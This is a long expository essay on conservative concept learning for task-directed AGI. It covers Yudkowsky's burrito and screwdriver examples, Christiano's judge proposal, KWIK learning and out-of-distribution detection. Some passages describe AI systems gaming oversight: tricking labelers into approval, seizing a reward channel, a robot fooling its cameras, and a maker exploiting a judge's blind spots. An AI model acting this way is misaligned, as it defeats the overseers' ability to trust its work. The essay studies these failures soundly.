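# Conservative concept boundaries for task-directed AGI

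## The problem: a concept narrow enough to be safe and broad enough to use

A Task AGI is an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities across many domains, at or above human level) that does limited jobs for its users and stops when each job is done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term aims in the world on its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) that a genie might be safer because it can ask its users when something is unclear, its job has an end, and it needs only as much power as the job takes. His running example is a system that users could safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It would not paint everything else pink to be sure of covering every car, or use cheaper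 white paint under pink light.

Somebody still has to tell the system what a car is. Hardly anyone can define an everyday object without leaving gaps, so the obvious approach is to let the system learn the concept from examples, as is routine in machine learning. The problem arises when the system uses the concept to make something. An ordinary classifier sorts photographs that other people took, and most of them resemble the ones it learned from. But a Task AGI searches among all the objects it could make for one that fits its learned rule. Many of these objects are things nobody has ever photographed or thought of, and some fit the rule even though the people who gave the examples would immediately reject them. The system may well find these edge cases first, since a strange object is often easier to make than a normal one, or scores higher.

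Yudkowsky called the task of keeping edge cases out of a concept "the problem of conservatism", and he put it first on his 2016 list of Task AGI problems that seemed ready for technical work. Later items included limiting side effects, noticing when examples are ambiguous, and getting a system to stop once the job is done well enough.

### The number list

Yudkowsky's definition is on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A conservative concept, according to Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, is one whose boundary is fairly simple and also lets in as few things as possible. He illustrates it with a guessing game. One player has a numerical concept in mind and says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. At least four rules fit all seven answers:

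| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | New numbers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |
| All odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| All primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

The concept "all odd numbers" is simple, but it includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. A list of only the known examples avoids this error, but a system that used it could never accept anything new. Yudkowsky wants something in between. He calls the odd numbers from 3 to 19 simple and conservative, and the primes in that range slightly more complicated and more conservative still. He does not choose between them, and his definition does not specify how much simplicity to give up for more conservatism.

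Emma Borhanian raised a further difficulty in a comment. With so few numbers to cover, the bare list may not be more complex than "all primes from 3 to 19". Borhanian thought it would take more examples before bringing in the concept of a prime made for a simple rule. With so few examples, the rule is shorter than the list only if the learner already has that concept. The boundary therefore depends on the learner's existing concepts as well as on the examples, and the users of an advanced system may have a poor idea of what those concepts are.

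### Smiling faces and burritos

Yudkowsky had in mind an older case. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky recalled his objection that such an AI might end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The Arbital article restates the objection in terms of boundaries. The AI learns the simplest concept that separates the smiling faces in its training examples from everything else. It then comes under heavy optimization pressure, meaning that it searches very hard for whatever scores best. The same matter yields far more molecular smiles than whole human ones, so the AI makes molecular ones.

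In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more for dramatic effect than for truth. Elsewhere he answered that people able to build a superintelligence would also be able to make it recognize human expressions reliably. A very capable system could surely tell a molecule from a face, but that does not settle how it should classify the molecule. The smile of someone with severe facial burns may also be unlike anything in the training examples, and most people would count it as a smile. The system therefore can't decide whether something is a smile just by noticing that it is unusual. A conservative concept excludes unusual cases by default. This may exclude the burned person's smile along with the molecule, which is a real loss, but a much smaller one than losing the galaxy.

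A conservative concept applied to Hibbard's proposal might cover only smiles on the faces of actual humans who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a solution, and in the same passage he imagined the system producing such smiles with heroin, because heroin is an existing drug and people already smile on it. He claimed only that this outcome is closer to the intended one than the molecules are, and that conservatism might be one safety component among several.

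The burrito problem is a more everyday version. The task is to get a Task AGI to make a real burrito that a person can safely eat. The users show it five burritos and five other things. The concept it learns must cover more than those five exact arrangements of molecules, or it could never make a sixth burrito. But the concept must also exclude a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, which would qualify under a concept as broad as "anything made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen".

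Why not simply show the system a poisoned burrito and label it bad? Because a learner that looks for the simplest boundary adds an exception only when an example forces it to. One burrito with botulinum toxin in it forces an exception for botulinum toxin. It need not force one for ricin, and after the users have added a ricin burrito to the bad examples there is still radioactive iodine-131. Each label closes one gap, and the users have to think of every gap beforehand. Yudkowsky hoped that conservatism would move some of this work onto the good examples. All five burritos happen to be free of poison, and a sufficiently narrow concept would stay close to them in that respect too, without anyone having thought of iodine. (The concept has to cover burritos themselves and not pictures of them, since a poisoned one can look the same.)

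But the five burritos have much else in common. Perhaps they all came from one kitchen and contained beans. A narrow concept will tend to keep those features too, because nothing in the examples shows that the absence of poison matters and the presence of beans doesn't. The users can broaden the concept where they want to by showing a wider range of safe burritos. This is easier than listing poisons, since they only need to vary what they already know to be safe, but a broader concept does require more examples.

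Yudkowsky applied the same thinking years later, when he included a list of principles for a limited AI in a work of fiction. A reader reposted the list as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* (corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it). One principle is to draw every boundary by ruling things in rather than out. Another is to use an ordinary banana wherever one will do.

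### Whether this is only a cautious classifier

A reader of the Arbital article asked whether the whole idea came down to a simple classifier that avoids false positives, a false positive being something that the system accepts and the user would not. Another commenter wrote the suggestion out as a quantity for the learner to minimize:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (regularization)

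Regularization here is a penalty for complexity, weighted by λ, a number between 0 and 1. The penalty for wrongly accepting something is a hundred times the penalty for wrongly rejecting it, which looks cautious.

The heavier penalty on false positives does not do what Yudkowsky wanted if the learner measures its error rates on the examples, as learners generally do. All four rules classify the seven numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero and multiplying one of them by 100, or by a million, has no effect. Only the complexity penalty distinguishes the rules, and it favors "all odd numbers". A heavy penalty on false positives helps only when the examples include something that a bad rule wrongly accepts, and the dangerous cases are the ones that nobody thought to include.

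Yudkowsky gave a similar answer. He objected that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out how this one would do it. The examples may be ambiguous in ways the users don't know about. The system then lacks the information to work out what they meant, and the simplest rule that fits is a guess. It can, however, stay very close to the examples the users approved. The questioner then asked whether existing techniques for trading false negatives against false positives would find a conservative boundary by default. Judging by the example of the seven numbers, they would not, unless they also penalized a rule for how much it accepts outside the examples.

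### MIRI's version

In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* that it would spend about half its time on a new agenda of eight research topics aimed at systems descended from current machine learning. Conservative concepts were the fifth topic. The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of a system that learns what a screwdriver is from detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. The designers want a fairly average screwdriver.

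The learned concept can be too broad or too narrow. If the system learns the simplest concept that fits the examples, it may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap and easy to produce but useless. If it learns the smallest concept that fits, only the 10,000 scanned objects count as screwdrivers. The system cannot copy any of those to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

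To explain the pull towards tiny screwdrivers, Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad. Suppose that the learned rule checks a screwdriver's shape and the proportion of handle to shaft, but not its size, and that the system is trying to keep costs down. A smaller screwdriver takes less steel, so the system reduces the size until the machinery can go no smaller. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* adds that this result is systematic, not an accident of vague instructions. A random choice among the things that fit the rule might occasionally be odd, but the highest-scoring choice tends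 to lie at an extreme.

Russell's "often" is an important qualification. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a later post, opens by noting that his claim is not obviously true. The claim probably holds when the system drives some of the k variables to values they would never naturally take, but it may fail when those variables need only reach plausible values. By that standard, requesting one decent screwdriver is much less dangerous than requesting as many as possible. But the designers can easily reintroduce maximization. In the naive method that Taylor and colleagues describe, the system produces whatever object its classifier accepts with the greatest confidence. This maximizes the classifier's confidence, and the odd objects found near that maximum are the ones that the 10,000 non-screwdrivers are likely to have missed.

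MIRI also distinguished conservatism from a related topic on the agenda, detecting inductive ambiguity, which arises when several reasonable concepts fit the examples but classify a new case differently. In the announcement's example, a cooking robot finds the fridge understocked and the cat nearby. A robot built to detect ambiguity would notice that it is unsure whether cats are food and ask. A conservative robot would assume that they are not, because a cook does less harm by recognizing too few foods than too many. MIRI acknowledged in the announcement that nobody had a clear idea of how to formalize this.

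Taylor and colleagues went further. They were unsure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural kind, meaning a category that exists to be discovered, like gold, rather than one people define for convenience. If there is a natural boundary somewhere between the simplest concept and the smallest, researchers can look for it and test whether a learner has found it. If there is none, the right width is whatever the users of a given system find acceptable, and someone has to set it separately for burritos and for screwdrivers.

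### Christiano's objection

The most sustained criticism had come a few months earlier, in March 2016, from Paul Christiano, a researcher who favored training AI systems on human judgments of what they do. He thought Yudkowsky was starting in the wrong place, because nearly everything on the list of Task AGI problems could become part of an ordinary learning problem. For example, if people reject plans with huge side effects, the system learns to avoid them. Researchers could then find out empirically which parts are hard to learn and save their special efforts for those. Yudkowsky did not oppose trying both approaches, but he worried that nobody could test the disagreement before it mattered, because a learner might do perfectly on test problems that resembled its training and fail on the ones that did not.

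Christiano first proposed that the system should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like object. In the comments on his Arbital list, Yudkowsky replied with a case in which the good examples are all fresh and the bad ones all stale. A system that maximizes the probability of a "yes" might remove every trace of staleness and keep going, making something fresher than any burrito has ever been. Or it might learn a model of the people doing the labeling and make an object whose appearance tricks them into a confident "yes". He granted that a system that considered enough hypotheses and tried to satisfy all of them might turn out conservative without further help, but he was not confident that a moderately powerful one would.

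Christiano's (2016) case rests on a distinction between two hopes that designers may have. They may hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new objects in the way they intended. Christiano felt hopeless about this. Alternatively, they may define a burrito as whatever a certain judge would accept given enough time, where the judge is a process they can actually run, and hope only that the AI makes no mistakes about the verdict. He argued that conservatism needs no special work in this second case. If the system can easily learn the narrower concept "definitely a burrito", ordinary training already gives it a reason to use that concept, because making definite burritos earns a high reward.

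Yudkowsky said that he did not follow this. He asked whether it was not much simpler to generalize cautiously from a few burritos than to define an ideal judge, who would have to catch every poison that people could detect given enough computing power. He also asked whether the judge was supposed to be a tamper-proof machine, since otherwise the system might seize the reward channel, the mechanism that delivers its score, or use a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano himself had passed on a small example of a fooled judge that he had heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Christiano believed that the team had fixed this by letting the robot also sense the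 positions of its joints.

He replied to Yudkowsky that the difficulty depends on how powerful the judge has to be. He agreed that the judge would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful. But he thought it more likely, though not certain, that a judge modestly more powerful than the maker would be enough, and that designers would have the resources to run one. They need to run the judge on only about 1% of the maker's outputs, so it can use 50 times the maker's resources on each and still increase the total by only about half. The judge can also inspect each step of a plan before the maker takes it, look into the maker's computation, and change the training to make that computation easier to understand.

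A judge may still fail even if it is smarter than the maker whose work it scores. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with observing that some bad actions, such as plagiarism, are easier to carry out than to detect. A clever reader can fail to notice that a much less intelligent machine has copied a novel. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, maximizing the judge's score amounts to maximizing real quality only if the judge's estimates are efficient relative to the maker, meaning that the maker cannot predict the judge's errors. This is hard to arrange even when the judge is smarter. Christiano accepted this, since the maker might happen to think of something that the judge did not. He called finding a strategy that lets the judge win anyway probably the biggest open problem for his approach, and Yudkowsky did not reply.

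## Rules for learning a narrow concept from examples

A system without a reliable judge has only its examples and some procedure for extending them to new cases. Learning theorists were already studying a very narrow procedure of this kind in the 1980s.

### The smallest rule that fits

Suppose the system describes each burrito by a list of measurements, such as weight, salt and temperature. It records the lowest and highest value of each measurement among the five good burritos, and accepts a new object only if all its measurements fall within those ranges. The accepted region is a rectangle for two measurements and a higher-dimensional box for more than three. If one measurement is the amount of botulinum toxin, and none of the five burritos contains any, its range is zero to zero. The box then excludes every burrito laced with botulinum, even though the system was given no poisoned examples.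 But if botulinum affects none of the measurements, the system will accept a lethal burrito whose weight, salt and temperature are within range.

This is a case of the closure algorithm from learning theory. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) defines it for any class of candidate concepts. The system accepts a case only if every candidate that fits the examples contains it, so the accepted region is the overlap of those candidates. When the candidates are boxes, their overlap is also a box, and it is the smallest one around the good examples. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes that the bad examples don't affect the result.

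If the true concept is among the candidates, it is one of the sets whose overlap the system accepts, so the system has no false positives. This guarantee covers every possible object, including those that look nothing like the examples, so no amount of searching will find an exception. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, trace the study of learning without false positives to work by Natarajan in 1987.

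However, the smallest candidate that contains all the examples can include things outside the true concept if the true concept is not itself a candidate. In the number game, suppose the candidates are all unbroken runs of whole numbers. The smallest run containing 3, 5, 13 and 19 goes from 3 to 19. It includes 4 and 14, which the player has already rejected, so the true concept is not a run. The same failure could be harder to spot with burritos. Suppose that two additives are harmless separately but poisonous together, and that one good burrito contained the first and another the second. The box would allow a burrito containing both.

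The other cost is refusals. Take a sixth burrito from the same kitchen and a measurement that varies continuously, such as weight. Any of the six is equally likely to be the lightest or the heaviest, so the new one falls outside the range of the other five with probability 2/6 and inside it with probability 4/6. If ten measurements vary independently, it falls inside on all ten with probability (4/6)^10, or about 2%. The system refuses 98 of every 100 ordinary burritos. With 1,000 examples the probability of acceptance is (999/1001)^10, about 98%. But if the system takes 1,000 varying measurements instead of ten, acceptance drops again to about 14%. Adding measurements is how the box comes to exclude more dangers, and each one that varies among good burritos also costs some good burritos. (A toxin that ordinary burritos never contain costs nothing, because its range is zero for the examples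 and for the newcomer.)

The problem is smaller than these figures suggest for a Task AGI, because it has to make burritos rather than classify burritos made by others. It can aim for the middle of the box, and it fails only if its equipment is too imprecise to land inside, as happened with the system that would accept only 10,000 exact screwdrivers.

Hanneke also proved a bound on how fast the refusals decline. With m examples, the error of the closure algorithm is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For boxes with ten measurements, d is 20. The bound holds for every class in which overlaps of concepts also belong to the class, and no procedure can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

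Other classes are much harder to learn. Suppose the real requirement is a limit on some weighted sum of salt and fat. Each candidate is then a half-plane, meaning everything on one side of a straight line. The overlap of all the half-planes that contain the examples is the area inside a string pulled tight around them. If the good burritos lie on a circle when plotted, every new one falls outside that area, however many examples the system has seen. Ben-David and colleagues restate a theorem that no procedure can reliably learn this class from good examples alone.

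Some learners must output one of the candidates, because their users insist on a rule of a certain simple form and the overlap of several simple rules may not have that form. Ben-David and colleagues proved that such learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and, for any tolerance η, there is a list of fitting candidates of which at most a fraction η accept any given case outside the overlap. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the examples. The learner picks a candidate from the list at random, and for some classes only a random choice works. But the rule it picks may accept things outside the overlap. Yudkowsky asked for a boundary that is both simple and narrow, and for some classes requiring a simple rule means giving up the guarantee against false positives.

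### Penalties for size

The closure algorithm also has to treat every "good" label as correct. If someone mislabels one poisoned burrito as good, the box expands to include its dose of poison. A learner that is penalized for the size of its concept could leave that burrito out.

Alex Turner proposed a price of this kind in the post *Open-Category Classification*. In words, the learner minimizes

loss = prediction error + λ × complexity + g(share of all possible inputs that the rule accepts)

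where g, which Turner left open, turns the share into a penalty large enough to matter. Unlike the hundredfold penalty suggested on Arbital, Turner's also counts accepted cases that nobody has labeled, so it can separate rules that fit the examples equally well. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, "all odd numbers" accepts 50%, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 make up 9%, the primes in that range 7%, and the bare list 4%. The size term favors the list, the complexity term favors "all odd numbers", and the weights determine where the learner ends up between them.

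Multiplying the prediction error by the size, instead of adding the two, would reward a rule for calling everything unknown. Such a rule has size zero, so the product is zero however many examples it gets wrong. A reader of the post considered multiplying them and then noticed this problem.

Any such penalty depends on how someone chooses to describe the cases, because "size" has no meaning until they do. If the game allows numbers up to a million, the three narrow rules each accept less than a thousandth of one percent, and the penalty hardly distinguishes them. Or suppose a rule allows up to 1 part per million of some contaminant, and possible burritos contain between 0.0001 and 100. On an ordinary scale, the rule accepts about 1% of the range. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, it accepts two thirds. The rule and the burritos are the same, but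 the choice of scale determines whether the learner has a strong or weak reason to tighten the limit. Changing the scale does not affect the box method, since the highest value stays the highest, but changing the features does, say from length and width to area and proportions.

Complexity has the same weakness because it depends on the learner's existing concepts, as Emma Borhanian's comment on Arbital brought out. If a rule penalizes both size and complexity, the designers must therefore choose the right description for each, as well as the right weights.

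The share is also hard to compute. For a decision tree, a program can add it up exactly from the branches. A neural network that classifies images has too many possible inputs to count, so Turner suggested compressing each image to a short list of coordinates and probing that smaller space from the outside to find where the accepted regions begin. The number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The compression also must not give unfamiliar inputs the same coordinates as familiar ones. A compressor trained only on wholesome burritos is unlikely to keep a coordinate for poison.

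### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

Some questions can't be answered from the examples, however the learner uses them. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a clear counter and later finds a vase there. Its training is compatible with broken vases being good, bad or neutral. If the robot knew to ask, a person could tell it which in one word.

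Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave a formal account of a learner that does know. In their framework, called KWIK after the title, the learner may answer "I don't know" and then receives the correct answer, but when it does commit itself it must be right. Its don't-knows must also stay below a fixed bound. The simplest KWIK learner keeps a list of candidate rules, answers when all of them agree, and otherwise asks and strikes out the rules that were wrong. Suppose that the candidates in the number game are the odd numbers, the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and the primes from 3 to 19:

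| New number | Odd | Odd, 3 to 19 | Prime, 3 to 19 | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| 8 | No | No | No | Rejects |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Asks |
| 21 | Yes | No | No | Asks |

If the player says no to 9, only the primes remain and the learner needs no more questions. If the player says yes, that rules out the primes, and asking about 21 distinguishes the other two rules. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner needs at most two questions for three candidates.

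Before it makes any queries, this learner accepts exactly what the closure algorithm would accept with the same candidates, but the closure algorithm rejects 9 and 21 without querying them. Taylor and colleagues suggested that a conservative concept could be defined as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. How much that definition includes depends on the list of candidates. If someone adds "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" to the list, 7 becomes ambiguous too, and if every possible set of numbers is a candidate, the learner has to query every new number.

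Li and colleagues let an adversary choose the inputs in KWIK, so Turner's post is wrong to object that the framework assumes test cases drawn independently from a single distribution. Allowing adversarial inputs makes KWIK interesting for a system that searches for strange objects, because such a system supplies its own test cases.

The learner assumes that one of its candidates is correct. If the concept is actually "numbers ending in 3, 5 or 9", which fits all seven of the player's answers but is not one of the three candidates, the learner makes a mistake on 7. All three candidates include 7, so it accepts the number without asking, although the 3, 5 or 9 rule excludes it. A later version, agnostic KWIK, tolerates some failures of this assumption, but Taylor and colleagues report that it may need a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

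Even without that complication, the number of questions can grow exponentially. Suppose that a burrito is safe if it meets every condition on some unknown sublist of n yes-or-no conditions. Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 conditions. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 in this case. Its mistakes are all refusals of good burritos, because it says "yes" only when a burrito is safe under every sublist that is still possible. KWIK forbids wrong refusals as strictly as wrong acceptances, and this accounts for many of the extra questions. A Task AGI that can turn down some good burritos and still do its job does not need the stronger guarantee, provided that somebody tells it when it has turned one down.

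Another way to save questions is to allow mistakes but limit the harm they do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. The agent relies on local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

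That assumption is not enough, because Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent cannot ask about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the risks accumulate over the rounds.

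The outcome changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too flexible. For one of the two standard measures of flexibility, the inputs must also contain some randomness. The agent then follows policies that have matched the mentor so far, and asks the mentor whenever its situation is too far from every case in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds on which it asks. That share falls slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10.

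*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward in a world where their actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. The agent's total shortfall against the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. This result also requires local generalization, which is an awkward assumption for poison because two burritos that differ only in a trace of botulinum are nearly identical by most measures. The theorems work with any measure of distance that satisfies the assumption, but somebody has to supply one that places the poisoned burrito far from the clean one.

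### Comparing a question with the training data

The rules so far need a list of candidates that includes the true one. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, first author of MIRI's agenda, proposed a rule that doesn't need such a list, and *Open-Category Classification* cites it as earlier work on the same problem. Her system starts with a classifier that does well on its training questions. For each new question x, it uses the classifier's answer or refers the question to a person, for a fixed penalty. It has the probability of x in training, p_train(x), and predicts the probability that x comes up next, p_test(x).

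Nobody knows how much harm the classifier's answer to a particular question would do. Training shows only that the harm averages at most 1 unit over training questions. Let π(x) be the probability that the system uses the classifier's answer to x, and suppose the designers want the expected harm to stay below a budget d, however the harm is distributed. The worst case puts all of it on one question. Since the training average must stay at 1, the harm there can be as large as 1/p_train(x). The expected harm on the next question is then

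p_test(x) × π(x) / p_train(x)

and keeping it below d requires π(x) ≤ d × p_train(x)/p_test(x). If every question meets this limit, harm spread over many questions stays within the budget too, because it can be at most d times the training average. The system should answer as often as the limit permits, which gives the rule

π(x) = min(1, d × p_train(x)/p_test(x))

When d = 2, the system always answers a familiar question that has probability 0.01 in both training and prediction, because the ratio is 1. If a strange question had probability 0.000001 in training but has probability 0.1 in prediction, the system answers it once in 50,000 times. A higher d means fewer referrals and more risk, and Taylor chooses the value that minimizes the worst-case total of the two.

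The rule still uses the classifier on the strange question once in 50,000 times. The harm could be as high as a million units, but the rule accepts this small chance because the expected harm is exactly the 2 units in the budget. Taylor found it somewhat worrying that her system would use the classifier on every point with some probability, and suspected a flaw in the approach. She also listed other problems with the rule. It needs accurate predictions of which questions will come up, and it assumes that harms from separate answers add up and that answering one question does not affect which questions come later. If the data carry timestamps, every new question has a date that never occurred in training, so the system refers almost everything to a person. Somebody has to decide that dates do not matter, just as somebody had to decide what to measure about a burrito.

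The rule would also make the system refuse nearly everything it planned if it picked one exact design to judge. The design's p_test would then be 1, while its p_train would be tiny even for a very ordinary burrito. The system can avoid this by choosing at random among ordinary designs. Taylor took the mathematics from her earlier work on quantilizers, which choose actions partly at random.

### Existing methods in MIRI's agenda

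Taylor and colleagues also asked whether the machine-learning methods of 2016 might already produce conservative concepts. One candidate was adversarial training, in which engineers look for inputs that fool a classifier, label them correctly and train on them. A commenter on Arbital thought that classifiers trained this way might be finding more conservative boundaries. Taylor and colleagues gave two reasons for doubt. People have to label many weird objects that may be hard to judge, and even after this training, other inputs still fooled the neural networks of the time.

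Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behavior. Its naive forms have the same defect as an ordinary classifier, and a system that maximizes the inferred goals ends up at edge cases.

Generative adversarial models, by contrast, would give a very strict form of conservatism, perhaps too strict to satisfy. One network makes objects while a second tries to tell them from the real examples, and the first improves until the second no longer can. But a system may be much better at noticing small differences than at avoiding them. If it cannot obtain the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, for example, the second network can reject every screwdriver it makes.

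A less strict approach would compare only the important features. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, could pick out those features for a screwdriver, and the system could make new objects that match the examples on those features alone. But the autoencoder is also a learned network, and it may compress some bizarre objects to the same features as an ordinary screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues thought that good anomaly detection, the automatic recognition of unusual inputs, might ease some of these problems. They proposed combining it with compression and looking for cases where the combination failed.

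## How well systems recognize unfamiliar cases

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is closely related to the anomaly detection MIRI hoped for in 2016, has since grown into a large field. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the data a system learned from. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks. If the score is above a threshold, the system abstains, meaning it stops or asks a person instead of acting.

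Researchers usually report two measures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not measure the error rate at any particular one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar ones.

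Such a detector resembles a conservative concept in that both exclude whatever is unlike the examples, without anyone having to list what might be wrong with it. But being unlike the examples is different from being unacceptable. A good burrito on a blue plate may look nothing like the five that the users showed, while a burrito laced with botulinum may look just like them. Specialists call the blue plate a covariate shift, because the right label stays the same, and a new kind of thing a semantic shift. Both make an input unfamiliar, but users want the system to cope with new plates and stop at new ingredients.

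### Confidence and likelihood

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple score that became the field's baseline. An image classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on, and their detector rejects an image if the top class gets too little. For example, it might accept an image classified as a cat with 98% confidence but reject one classified as a cat with 55%. The idea also applies to language models. In tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, Plaut and two co-authors found that more confident answers were more likely to be right, even where training for chat had made the percentages themselves unreliable. But these were ordinary questions with a correct answer among the options, and an unfamiliar input may have no correct option.

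Another approach is to train a generative model on familiar data to estimate how probable each input is, then reject improbable inputs. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that generative image models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. This is possible because the most probable input can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, for example, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

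Designers also cannot find the best detector just by modeling the familiar data better, because the best detector depends on unfamiliar data they have not seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centered on 2. A detector that rejects numbers far from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of about 0.86, and one that rejects only large numbers has an AUROC of 0.92. If the unfamiliar numbers center on −2 instead, the two-sided detector still gets 0.86, but the one-sided detector gets 0.08.

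*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Zhen Fang and colleagues, proves that if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, no procedure that learns from familiar data alone can approach the best available detector for every possible kind of unfamiliar data, however many examples it gets. The paper also finds conditions under which detection is learnable, but these restrict what the unfamiliar data can be. A designer who knows roughly what will go wrong can therefore hope for a good detector, but Yudkowsky wanted protection from dangers nobody had thought of.

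### What current detectors miss

Li, Lu and colleagues found that the 2016 baseline is still competitive with much more elaborate methods. They also argue that nearly the whole field has been measuring the wrong thing. A classifier's confidence reflects which of its own classes fits best. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat because the airplane shares whatever feature the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

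The team tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on confidence and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. On pictures of stripes, they did about as well as guessing. The classifiers also gave low confidence to familiar photographs showing several objects, because more than one label was correct.

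In a language test, a model was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it accepted as familiar at least 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task with different sentences. The benchmark still counts accepted SNLI examples as false positives, although a user might well have wanted an answer to them.

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. They fail if the network never learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and a distance-based detector picked out dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. To see how much of the problem lay in the features, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both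 familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups, although it had seen unfamiliar images in training, which a real detector would not have. Performance improves slowly with larger networks and more training data. Using features from the largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of new classes, and ordinary detectors using the same features did worse.

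Showing a system some unfamiliar examples in advance can help it recognize others, but not all of them. The same team trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It learned to put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class too, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned to accept. The ricin burrito raises the same difficulty because it closely resembles an ordinary burrito. In another experiment, the team trained a classifier to be unsure about a broad collection of outside images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of things it already knew, which are comparable to a familiar burrito on a new plate.

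Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, flag an input as unfamiliar when the networks disagree, much as a KWIK learner asks when its candidate rules disagree. But training the networks on more familiar data tends to make them agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues found that a related method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training data grew. KWIK also assumes that one of the candidate rules is right, but there is no guarantee that any network in an ensemble is.

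### The coin that moved

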